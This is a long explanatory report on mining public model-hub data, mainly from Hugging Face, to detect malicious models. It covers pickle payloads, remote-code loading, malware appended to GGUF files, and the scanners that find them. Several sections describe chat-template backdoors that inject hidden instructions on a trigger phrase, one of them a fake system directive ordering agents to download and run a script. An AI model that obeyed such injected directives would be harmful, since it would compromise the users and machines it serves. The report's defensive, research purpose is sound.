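# Using public model-hub data to detect emerging machine learning security risks

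## What is on a public model hub, and how can it warn of attacks?

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish and download machine learning models. Hugging Face is by far the largest; others include ModelScope and Kaggle. People mostly go there for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let them run the model without paying to train it again. Security researchers use hubs to look for signs of attacks, because an attacker who wants to reach victims through a hub has to publish there, leaving files, an account name and a dated edit history that anyone can see.

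Each model on a hub has its own repository, a folder containing the weights, configuration files, sometimes Python code, and a model card (the publisher's description page). Hugging Face keeps its repositories in Git, a version-control system for source code, so saved changes stay on record and an outsider can compare a file with last month's copy. The site also counts downloads. Companies and universities can group their accounts into organisations, but people can also publish without an institution. A publisher can sign a change with a cryptographic key, though as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out, a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe.

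Hugging Face has grown fast. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reported a little over 60,000 models on the hub, already fifty times as many as on the next largest. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 in July 2024. When Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389, too many for any team to inspect by hand.

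### Why downloading a model can be like installing software

Although a model is mostly numbers, like a photograph, it often behaves more like an installed program, which runs on the user's computer with access to their files.

Jiang and colleagues describe model hubs as imitations of software registries such as NPM and PyPI, from which JavaScript and Python programmers download ready-made components. In their comparison, a model package contains everything a software package does, including code and dependencies, plus weights and other machine learning material. The twelve practitioners they interviewed also chose models much as programmers choose components. Model hubs are therefore vulnerable, like software registries, to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts something harmful into a component and waits for victims to build it into their own systems.

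Such an attack relies on trust, and Zhao and colleagues assume in their threat model that users generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors, and put convenience ahead of checking. An attacker can exploit that trust by taking over a reputable account with a leaked access token, or by registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. Volunteers also act as middlemen between model makers and users. Makers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers then produce quantised versions, with the numbers rounded so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Many people run a volunteer's copy and have never used the original.

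### Three routes to harm

The oldest attack route is through pickle, Python's own format for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, saves weights this way by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows in sequence to rebuild the saved object. One kind of instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it. This makes complicated objects easier to rebuild, but it also lets whoever made the file choose which functions run on the machine that loads it. Hugging Face demonstrates the problem with a doctored file that runs an inserted command and then returns the original data intact. A victim who loads such a file without restrictions may therefore still get a working model.

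New model designs often need code that the standard loading library does not include, so publishers put Python files in the repository and users decide whether to let them run. In Hugging Face's library, users give permission through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. In November 2026, the security company JFrog caught an account using this setting to steal credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's Python files, which ran before the loader had read any weights. The account's second model had no weights. A safe weights format does not protect against this kind of attack, because the hostile code is in a separate file.

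The newest route is the chat template. A language model reads a conversation as one long stretch of text, with special marks to show who is speaking. A small program called the chat template produces that text before every reply. The model's publisher supplies the template, usually written in a templating language called Jinja2. Most users either don't know about it or think it only does formatting. But a template can also contain conditions and add words that never appear in the chat window.

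*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested altered templates on eighteen models. The templates produced exactly the same text as the originals unless the user's latest message contained a chosen trigger phrase. When it did, the template placed a hidden instruction at the very top of the text, ahead of anything the application's operator had written. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average with the trigger present, and the researchers measured no degradation without it. A developer who tries out such a model before adopting it will very likely see nothing wrong, and comparing its weights with those of the original model will show no difference. Fogel and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary instruction-following, not to a malfunction, and suspect that models that follow instructions better may be easier to exploit in this way.

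The damage a malicious chat template can do depends on what the model has access to. If the model can only produce text, the attacker can make it give wrong answers or planted links, but an agent that can run commands may carry out a hidden instruction. In one of the two campaigns that Düzgün found, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake system directive ordering any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

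### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

The three formats that matter most here differ in what they hold, and so in which of these routes they leave open.

| Format | What the file holds | Does opening it run code? | Where the chat template sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects, weights included | It can | In a separate file |
| Safetensors | A short text header, then numbers | No | In a separate file |
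| GGUF | Weights, settings and chat template together | No, by design | Inside the file |

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name and data type of each tensor (a block of numbers), and then the numbers. The file has nowhere to put a function call, but it also cannot describe the model's architecture, which has to come from the loading library or from custom code. Hugging Face also runs a tool that converts PyTorch files and offers the result to the model's owner, but Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignore the offer.

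GGUF, the usual format for running language models on personal computers, packs everything into one file. Zhao and colleagues sorted fifteen formats by how easily code can hide in them. They rated pickle and four close relatives insecure, gave the TensorFlow and Keras formats a middle grade, and called GGUF and safetensors secure. They also passed ONNX and NumPy files, both of which Casey and colleagues list as vulnerable. The 2024 verdict by Zhao and colleagues on GGUF still holds in the narrow sense that the format itself does not execute anything when a program opens it.

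In the larger of the two campaigns Düzgün describes, which he calls Mir2k, the attacker hid a Windows program at the end of a GGUF model file. The program gives an outsider remote control of the computer. A GGUF file records where its weights begin and end, and the programs that load it ignore anything after them, so the hidden program would not have run by itself. Some days after the upload, the attacker rewrote the chat template so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to copy. That command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The safetensors format would have blocked the appended program, because its loader rejects a file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly. The attacker could still have planted the malicious instructions, since a safetensors repository has the same kind of template in a separate file.

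Fogel and colleagues report that in April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files, which contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. With so few templates, a new or altered one should be easy to notice if someone is monitoring them.

### From hub data to threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is collected and analysed evidence about attacks and attackers that helps defenders decide what to do. Neither a list of three million repositories nor the raw output of a scanner is threat intelligence. Turning such data into threat intelligence takes fairly concrete work, and Düzgün's study goes through nearly all of it.

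Düzgün first collected data from every public model repository on the hub. He then looked for signals, which are observable features that make a security risk more likely. In this case, they were templates that slip in extra instructions and bytes that follow the last tensor. A scanner that finds such a feature raises an alert, which means only that the model may be dangerous, so analysis has to determine whether it is. Düzgün worked out what the hidden program was and how the template would start it, and he attributed the five models he judged malicious to two actors. The edit history mattered because a template rewritten days after upload suggests planning, which a single snapshot of the file would not reveal.

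Düzgün then published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file hashes that other people can search for, along with detection rules for scanning files and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attack techniques. As a last step, companies can check their computers against the indicators, users can scan the GGUF files they already have, and the hub can take the models down. All five models were still online when he published, with 2,428 downloads in total.

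Some threat intelligence concerns attacks that have not happened yet. Pillar Security, a company that studies AI systems, demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, sixteen months before Düzgün reported criminals using them. Anyone who took the demonstration seriously could have started collecting templates during that time.

### Four things that reports run together

A headline about "malicious models" may refer to any of four quite different situations, and the right response depends on which it is.

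A library vulnerability is a flaw in the software that loads or runs models. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published one in SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users. One of SGLang's functions ran chat templates without a sandbox, which normally isolates a template from the rest of the machine, so a crafted template could execute any Python code on the server. Wiz lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. Repairing the library fixes this flaw, but the library will still pass on the hidden instructions that Fogel and colleagues studied, which are stored in the same field of the same file, because templates are designed to add text to the model's input. An advisory of this sort does not mean that anyone has uploaded a model that exploits the flaw.

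Pickle is a risky file format because it runs code by design, and no fix can change that without breaking files that people rely on. A pickle file on a hub is therefore a reason for care, but very weak evidence of an attack. Even when a pickle file starts other programs, there may be an innocent reason, as the security company ReversingLabs concedes about its own detection rules.

A proof of concept is working code built to demonstrate an attack. Typical examples open the calculator on the user's computer or send a harmless signal to the researcher's server. Scanners are right to flag them, because the code does run. A live attack, such as Mir2k, uses the same techniques to harm whoever downloads the model.

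Telling the last two apart depends on intention, which a file does not record, so analysts have to infer it from what the payload would do and how the publisher presents the model. How many alerts hold up under that judgement is much disputed.

### Early discoveries, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful payloads on Hugging Face, most of them PyTorch files. This was one of the first well-documented finds on the site. JFrog was already checking all new uploads several times a day. The report's main example was a pickle file from a new account. The file opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to a remote machine and lets whoever controls that machine run commands on the victim's computer.

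JFrog concluded that the model might well be the work of researchers, but objected that a researcher should not publish a working payload aimed at a real address. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a second account posted a near-copy under a similar name, with a model card telling visitors not to download it. JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and let it connect to the address, but nobody sent any commands, and the connection dropped after a day. Users of another model from the second account, apparently victims, reported it as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog also remarked that most of the "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers and bug hunters, but did not explain how that fits with the figure of a hundred genuinely harmful models.

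On 6 February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) announced two more models with reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. Both pickle files were cut off shortly after the payload, and the scanner could not handle damaged files at the time. Python follows a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the payload before it reached the damage. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported the find as a discovery of malicious models, but included ReversingLabs' impression that the two looked more like a test of a new method. The details support that interpretation. Neither model imitated a popular one, and the publisher had compressed the files in a way that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open, so an ordinary user would have got an error message instead of an infection.

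ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January. The hub removed them in less than 24 hours, without waiting for the question of intent to be settled, and then changed its scanner to recognise threats in broken pickle files.

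## How is hub data collected and combined with other sources?

Anyone who wants to search all of Hugging Face must first build their own copy of its records because the site provides them in pieces. A script can download the pieces through the hub's API, which returns plain data instead of web pages. Most published accounts of this process come from academics who study the hub as a community, but security researchers need the same first steps.

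### A crawl of 2.7 million repositories

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model popular. On 28 February 2026 they crawled all 2,669,509 public model repositories on the hub. Their script requested the list of models 1,000 at a time, following the link to the next page in each reply. The list included each model's identifier (the publisher's account name and the model's name), creation date, downloads and likes. They then made two requests for every model, one for its details and one for its file tree, a list of the files with their sizes. Finally, they downloaded the model cards, which publishers store as README.md.

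Nine models appeared in the list twice. Wu and colleagues removed the duplicates without explaining them. The likely cause is that the list changes during a crawl, so a model can move from one page to the next and be collected twice. Presumably a model can also move to a page that has already been crawled and be missed, which is harder to notice.

The records need little storage space. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used much the same method for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, and their dataset took up about 10 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes without the model cards. They used registered accounts and consulted Hugging Face's staff, which seems sensible for anyone planning to send millions of requests.

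Security teams can copy these crawls but should not copy the filters that academics apply afterwards. Wu and colleagues dropped every repository that was less than 180 days old, was smaller than 300 mebibytes or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909 models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2,942,466 records but kept only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, because the hub's request limits and computing costs made it impractical to process the rest.

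Both choices make sense for studying models that people use, but they exclude most newly uploaded attacks. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, caught a reverse shell three days after its upload in March 2026. The publisher had presented it as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file tree listed a weights file of 10.2 kilobytes, which alone was enough to show that something was wrong. Wu and colleagues' age filter would have excluded the upload, and the size filter very probably would have too.

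### Fields and scan results

Hugging Face's *HfApi Client* documents what a script can get from each kind of request. These are the fields that matter most for security:

| Request | What the hub returns |
|---|---|
| List of models | Identifier, author, creation date, likes, tags and downloads over the last 30 days; optionally the latest commit hash, date of last change, file names and GGUF information |
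| One model | The same fields, plus file sizes and hashes and the model's overall scan status |
| File tree | Each file's path, size and hashes; optionally the last change to the file and its scan results |
| Commit history | Each change's identifier, authors, date, title and message |

The commit hash is the most useful field for monitoring. Git calculates a new one whenever a publisher saves a change, so comparing the latest hash with the last recorded one shows whether a repository needs checking again.

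For large files, the hub provides a SHA-256 hash, which malware databases also use to identify files by their contents. Small files usually come with only a Git hash, which Git calculates differently and which is of little use for searching those databases. Python code, configuration files and separate chat templates are nearly all small, so a collector has to download them and compute their SHA-256 hashes, which takes few resources.

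According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone saves a change. Scanning can take a few minutes. A file with no result may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so a collector should record the result as missing rather than treat the file as safe. The file tree includes scan results only if the script requests them, which reduces each page from 1,000 entries to 50. In Hugging Face's documented example, a file's results consist of an overall verdict, the names of any viruses and a check of the functions that a pickle file imports.

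Outside companies also scan the hub. As Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, the site shows findings from JFrog, and Hugging Face has a similar arrangement with Protect AI. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines, announced a collaboration with the hub in October 2025. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product does not, or the reverse. A single "unsafe" column would hide these disagreements, so it is better to record each scanner's result and date separately.

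### Reading only part of a large file

Model weights can take up many gigabytes, but the parts of a file that contain instructions are usually small. A script can download only the range of bytes it needs.

Düzgün explains that a GGUF file begins with a header, followed by a table of settings that includes the chat template, a table of the tensors, and then the weights. The collector reads the opening part, uses the tensor table to work out where the weights should end, and compares that position with the file size listed in the file tree. If the file is longer than it should be, the collector fetches the extra bytes.

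Sampling the end of every file would have failed with Mir2k. In one of the two models, about half a megabyte of filler came after the hidden program. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise.

Safetensors files are easier to inspect because Hugging Face's Python library can return the header of a file on the hub. PyTorch normally packs its pickle instructions and weights into a ZIP archive, which has an index at the end, so a script can read the index and then fetch only the instructions. But attackers can use other packaging. The reverse shell that Ali and Case caught used an older layout based on TAR, another archive format. When a file does not have the expected structure, it is safest to download all of it.

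Partial reading leaves the weights themselves unchecked. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study in which researchers hid malware in the weights by altering their least significant bits.

### What a full collection costs

The resource requirements below are for the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan. As of September 2025, a free account was limited to 1,000 API requests and 5,000 file downloads every five minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits*. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the total size of the hub's GGUF files at 2.56 petabytes across 226,310 repositories.

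| Task | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List all repositories | 3,274 requests | About 15 minutes |
| Fetch details and file tree for each | 6,546,778 requests | About 23 days |
| Fetch every model card | Up to 3,273,389 file downloads | Just over 2 days |
| Read every GGUF file in full | 2.56 petabytes | About 237 days at one gigabit per second |
| Run every model once | 3,273,389 models | About 674 days on one machine |

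Listing the hub is quick enough to do every day, or even every hour. Fetching the details is slow on a free account but not on an expensive one. Hugging Face's largest plan allows 100,000 API requests every five minutes for organisations that register their network addresses, and at that rate the crawl in the second row takes five and a half hours. In a crawl that lasts 23 days, the first and last records are collected more than three weeks apart, so each record needs its own date.

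Reading only the opening part of each GGUF file makes the download in the fourth row manageable. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files. If the opening part of each were 10 megabytes, which is only a guess, the total would be 18 terabytes, and the same connection could fetch that in about 40 hours.

The last row covers dynamic analysis, which means running a model in isolation and recording what it does. Ali and Case calculate that one copy of their system, ModelShield, can handle about 4,856 models a day, so 23 machines could analyze the whole hub in a month. A single machine would take too long to clear the backlog, but in theory it could keep up with new repositories, which averaged about 3,139 a day in 2025.

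The real margin is probably smaller. Wu and colleagues' crawl included 733,656 repositories created in the previous 180 days, or about 4,076 a day. Ali and Case also leave download time out of their figure and assume that no file is larger than 5 gigabytes. After their main test ended in early May, they kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. In that time it scanned 224,164 models, a little over 2,100 a day. The lower rate may reflect slow downloads or how many models they chose to scan.

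### Why checking new uploads is not enough

A scanner that looked only at new uploads would have missed the attack from the Hugging Face account Mir2k. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon, and the other two had harmless chat templates. On 26 November the attacker replaced those templates, and then replaced them again with a version that could find the model file anywhere in the user's folders.

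An old, unchanged file can also become suspicious. For example, once Hugging Face had updated its scanner to handle broken pickle files, any that had passed the old version needed checking again. The same applies when someone discovers a flaw in a library that loads models. An attacker who steals a publisher's access token can also change a repository that has been safe for years.

Researchers can learn of changes through webhooks, automatic messages that Hugging Face sends to their server when a chosen repository or account changes. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* lists separate events for creating, deleting and moving a repository and for changing its contents. Messages about content include the old and new commit hashes, so a script can fetch exactly what changed. Some messages are false alarms because they report changes that outsiders have proposed but the owner has not accepted.

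Each webhook can send only 1,000 messages a day, and a feed for the whole hub is available only by writing to Hugging Face. Webhooks therefore suit a watch list, such as important publishers and accounts already under suspicion. For everything else, a script can request the list of models sorted by last change and work backwards to the time of its previous check. Occasionally comparing every commit hash on the hub will catch anything this misses. How often to check depends on how quickly people download malicious models. ModelShield flagged one within an hour of its upload, when the hub already showed 126 downloads.

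Researchers also need to save copies of repositories as they go. The API can return the file tree as it stood at an earlier commit, but only while the repository exists. When the hub takes down a malicious model, anyone who did not save the files and edit history loses the evidence. Past download counts also disappear, because the standard figure covers only the last 30 days and each new figure replaces the previous one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced weekly downloads back to June 2020, but several of them worked at Hugging Face and they had its internal records. An outsider who wants a download history would have to use the data they released or start recording the counts themselves.

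### Joining hub records to other sources

Researchers match hub records with outside data to find out where a model came from, who uses it, or whether anyone has reported it. This requires a key, a value that appears in both sets of records.

Researchers trace lineage, the record of which model derives from which, mainly through a tag that gives the parent model's identifier and the kind of change, such as fine-tuning (further training). Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees, including one that traces 146 descendants of an IBM Granite model over five generations. If someone found a harmful template in the original model, the tree would show which repositories to check next.

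Publishers supply the tags, so the tags can be incomplete. Longpre and colleagues hired people to fill in the derivation and other details of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the hub's metadata often lacked them. An old tag can also lead to the wrong model, because an owner can move a repository and a stranger may later register the abandoned name. Hugging Face's webhook messages include a separate ID for each repository and its owner, which should be a safer key than the name.

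File hashes match exact copies of a file, even if their publishers give them different names. In the second campaign Düzgün found, an account called timdedid published three identical models, so a hash from one would have led to the other two. But changing a single byte or quantising the model again produces a different hash. Hashing the chat template separately partly solves this problem, because the same template can appear with many different sets of weights.

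The timdedid account also had a copy on Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers. By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious models, but Faisal reported that the Ollama copy was still available. The account name was the same on both sites, so a researcher might find such a copy by searching for the name, though different people can use the same name on different sites. Matching file hashes confirm a copy, but different hashes don't rule one out, since the attacker may have repackaged the model. Teams that cover several hubs may not find malicious models at the same rate on each. Ali and Case ran 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, all uploaded in a six-week period in 2026, and found nothing malicious in either group.

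Links to code and papers help show who made a model and who depends on it. Model cards often contain GitHub addresses, and the hub uses tags for scientific papers. Wu and colleagues mention PeaTMOSS, a dataset that links models to the GitHub projects that use them. A researcher can also search public code for a model's identifier, but this search will miss private code and programs that load the model from a local folder under another name.

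The usual key for matching hub data to package databases is a package URL, a standard string that gives a component's registry, name and version. Socket, a company that checks software packages for malware, lets customers look up Hugging Face models by package URL. A company can keep these identifiers in an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, data, licence and origin. Erfan and colleagues generated these lists for their 97,940 models. The basic structure was always complete, but details such as the model's limitations were often missing, and a tool that builds the list from hub metadata cannot add information the publisher left out.

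Vulnerability databases list the program and versions that each flaw affects. A hub record may name the library a model needs, but it cannot show which version a user has installed. After the SGLang flaw became public, a researcher could have searched the hub for templates that exploited it, but a company would have needed its own software inventory to find servers running a vulnerable version.

Incident databases are harder to match with hub data because they usually describe events in prose. An entry may name a company or product but give no repository, version or file hash, so someone has to read it and work out which model was involved. If the product has used several models, they may have to guess.

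Security reports contain more precise identifiers, but a researcher has to check what each one refers to. The SHA-256 hash that ThreatRoundup lists for Mir2k belongs to the hidden Windows program, not to either of the GGUF files, so searching the hub's file hashes for it would find nothing. To get a match, the researcher would have to extract the program from the first model and remove the filler after it, or extract and decompress the copy in the second.

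## How are model files inspected for harmful content?

A file hash can only identify copies of files that an analyst has already examined. To judge a new file, a scanner has to look inside it. Static scanning does this without running the file, unlike dynamic analysis. The simplest static checks compare a file's size and layout with those of a genuine model, without looking for code.

### Size and layout

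The reverse shell that Ali and Case caught, disguised as a Qwen2 model, is an extreme case of a file too small to be a real model. It was 10.2 kB, nearly 30,000 times smaller than the expected 300 MB. Publishers often store each weight in two bytes, in which case 10.2 kB holds about 5,100 weights and 300 MB holds 150 million.

A script can make the same comparison for most models that have a configuration file. The configuration usually gives the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary size, which the script can use to calculate how many weights there should be. Multiplying that number by the bytes per weight gives the expected size. The model's name is a less reliable guide because developers also publish miniature versions of well-known models for testing software. Adapters, which are small sets of weights that modify a larger model, need separate treatment because their files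 are naturally much smaller than the model's. Ali and Case found another malicious upload that imitated an adapter.

A size check misses any payload inside a full-sized, working model. It also depends on where the scanner's author sets the threshold. ModelShield, Ali and Case's own scanner, flags only files under 1 kB, so the false Qwen2 model was large enough to pass, and ModelShield caught it by running it. ModelShield's other structural checks look for files that fit more than one format, for Linux programs or shell scripts inside a model file, and for a mismatch between the framework in the model's description and the one the file was made for. (A framework is a library for building and running models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow.)

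The GGUF format allows a more exact check, because the tensor table gives the position of each block of weights. A scanner can calculate where the weights should end by adding the farthest tensor's offset and length to the position where the weights start, which Düzgün notes comes after some padding. Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000, and the farthest tensor starts 4,000,000,000 bytes after that and is 50,000,000 bytes long. The weights should then end at byte 4,056,000,000. If the file is 4,057,500,000 bytes long, the last 1.5 MB does not belong to any tensor in the table. A few spare bytes could be more padding, but 1.5 MB should be investigated.

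Programs that load GGUF files ignore the extra data, so the user gets no warning. The check works even if the attacker has compressed or encrypted the data, since it doesn't depend on recognising the contents. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish malware from data left behind by a badly written conversion tool.

Düzgün says data can hide in four places in a GGUF file. Criminals have used two of them, the end of the file and the chat template. His open-source tool, gguf-radar, looks for hidden bytes and suspicious templates, and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. ModelAudit, a scanner from the company Promptfoo, checks that the header is valid and searches the metadata for suspicious content, such as file paths that lead outside the model's own folder.

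### Chat templates

Checking a chat template means working out what text it adds to a conversation. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata as `tokenizer.chat_template`. Other formats usually keep it in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. A scanner should read the template from the file users download. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make the repository page show a clean template while the GGUF file contains a poisoned one.

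Some attacks on template engines try to escape the engine and run commands on the computer. A search for such code would have missed the templates that Düzgün found, which only use the template language's ordinary features to add text. More useful signs are a long passage of fixed text, a shell command, or a condition that depends on what the user has typed. None of these proves an attack, because harmless templates also contain conditions, and some add a standard message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. But when a harmless template tests the wording of a message, it usually checks for formatting marks, so a test for an everyday phrase deserves a closer look.

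A scanner can also run the template on a sample conversation and check the output. This would expose a template like Mir2k's, which added its instruction to every conversation once the attacker had switched it on. It would probably miss one like timdedid's, which activates only on a trigger phrase. Comparing the template with the original model maker's version should reveal both, if the scanner has a trustworthy copy of that version. Volunteers also correct mistakes in templates, so many differences will be harmless, and someone still has to read the changed lines.

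### Lists of forbidden functions

Most scanners focus on the pickle format. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025.

Hugging Face explains that a pickle file cannot define a new function and can only fetch functions already on the user's computer. An attacker who wants to run new code therefore has to supply it as text and fetch a function like Python's `exec`, which runs text as a program. This helps defenders because the name of the fetched function is visible in the file.

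Hugging Face's import scan reads the file with `pickletools`, a standard Python module that lists pickle instructions without executing them. The `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` instructions import a function, and `REDUCE` calls it. The site shows the imports next to each file and highlights suspicious ones. This scan addresses pickle exploits, which ClamAV does not cover.

PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses in its scanning, compares a file's imports with a list of dangerous ones. The tool's project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, demonstrates it on a model called "totally-harmless-model". PickleScan reports that the file imports `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and counts one "infected" file. The word "infected" overstates the result, because the tool has found a function that an attacker could use but hasn't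 examined what the function will do.

ModelScan, from the company Protect AI, applies the same idea to more formats. Besides pickle, it reads TensorFlow's SavedModel format and H5, an older format for models made with the Keras library. Both store a description of the model's calculations, which ModelScan also checks for risky components. One example is Keras's Lambda layer, which lets a publisher put their own Python function into the model.

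A list of forbidden functions is quick to apply, but its maintainers have to decide whether to include functions that have both good and bad uses. For example, `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, could help an attacker reach something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in model files and identified no malicious uses. A scanner that forbids `getattr` will flag many ordinary models, but one that allows it may miss an attack. Whether a use is malicious depends on what the file passes to the function, which a list of names doesn't cover.

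The lists are also incomplete. Python and its machine learning libraries contain a huge number of functions, and many can do the same job as a forbidden one. Hugging Face says it maintains its own lists on a best-effort basis. A scanner also has to unpack a file correctly before it can find any imports, and no scanner supports every kind of packaging. Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can exploit such gaps. Ali and Case tested four static scanners on 29 published evasion examples, and none caught all 29.

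### Lists of permitted functions

A defender can instead list the functions that a model may use and block all others, including unfamiliar ones. Fickling, a tool for analysing pickle files, can enforce such a list when a program loads a model. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says that developers can turn this on with one line of code.

PyTorch has its own version, weights-only loading, which became the default in version 2.6 (January 2025). It permits only a small set of PyTorch functions, so it blocks some benign models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something that weights-only loading forbids.

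Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, have responded by turning the protection off. Anyone who loads a flair model this way has to rely on scanners, and Hugging Face's scanner flags some of the imports in a popular flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless after checking its operations and the library's source code by hand, which few users would have the time or skill to do.

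Their system, PickleBall, automates this work by drawing up a separate list for each kind of model. A library defines each kind of model as a class, a piece of code that sets out what such an object contains. The code that trained a particular model is rarely public, but the library's code is, so PickleBall works from the class definition. It keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the model's own:

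- If the class has a special method for rebuilding its objects from a pickle file, PickleBall finds the function that this method relies on. It permits the file to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
- Otherwise, PickleBall permits the file to import the class, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

PickleBall repeats this until the queue is empty. It produces two lists, one of what the file may import and a shorter one of the functions it may call.

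When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module. If the file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder that does nothing, and stops with an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. This prevents some unnecessary refusals, which occur because an analysis of the source code can easily miss something that a model needs. Python makes such omissions likely by letting programmers leave out the types of variables and add attributes while a program runs. Even with the placeholders, PickleBall refused to load about a fifth of the harmless models in the PickleBall paper's test.

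A refusal is therefore weak evidence of an attack, since the model may only contain something the analysis didn't predict. PickleBall seems better suited to protecting someone who is about to load a model than to searching a hub for attackers. It also needs to know which library and class the model belongs to, and Kellas and colleagues had to make small changes to some libraries before they could analyse them. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

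### Tracing data through suspicious code

Reading an environment variable and sending a web request are both normal for a program. But a program that reads a secret access key from an environment variable and puts it in a web request is probably stealing the key. A scanner has to follow the data from one function to the next to tell the difference.

MalHug, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, inspects model files for harmful content without running the code. In one example, it examined a PyTorch model from a repository called gpt2-elite. It took the pickle file out of the model's ZIP archive and converted it into a readable list of instructions, which included a call to a Python function that runs text as code. MalHug then used Fickling to turn the instructions into something closer to ordinary Python, which showed that the text passed to that function was a complete script. MalHug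 extracted the script for further analysis.

The next step is taint analysis, which traces data from a source, where sensitive or suspicious data enters the program, to a sink, a function that can do harm with it. For data theft, the source might be the user's environment variables and the sink a function that sends data over the internet. For remote control, the source might be the text of a known reverse shell command and the sink a function that runs commands. MalHug maps how values move through the script and looks for a path from a source to a sink.

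Some dangerous material, such as a shell command or a scrambled block of text, has no function name to search for. MalHug searches for this material with YARA, a tool that checks files for predefined patterns.

MalHug handles Keras models similarly, converting any function stored in a Lambda layer back into Python source code and analysing that. It also checks dataset loading scripts, Python files that some publishers supply with their data, which PickleScan and ModelScan do not cover. For TensorFlow models, it only flags operations that read or write files. Zhao and colleagues went no further because these operations cannot directly run system commands. Later work suggests this is too lenient, since researchers have built TensorFlow models that steal a private key using only the library's own operations.

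MalHug still depends on predefined lists: it extracts code only when it finds an instruction or function listed as unsafe, and its taint analysis covers only the listed sources and sinks. Deliberately scrambled code can also hide the path from a source to a sink. As of 2024, Zhao and colleagues had not found any models that used scrambling to avoid analysis, but they expected that attackers might try it because they already do so with ordinary software packages.

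### What ModelShield records when a model runs

Dynamic analysis avoids much of this guesswork by recording a model's system calls while it runs. System calls are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program, use the network and so on. An attacker can write a payload in many different ways, but it normally has to make system calls to steal a file or open a connection.

Harmful system calls are hard to identify because a harmless model also makes thousands of calls. Loading a PyTorch model involves reading library files, checking for a graphics processor and starting background tasks. Ali and Case designed ModelShield to separate the model's activity from all other activity on the machine. The false Qwen2 model shows how it works.

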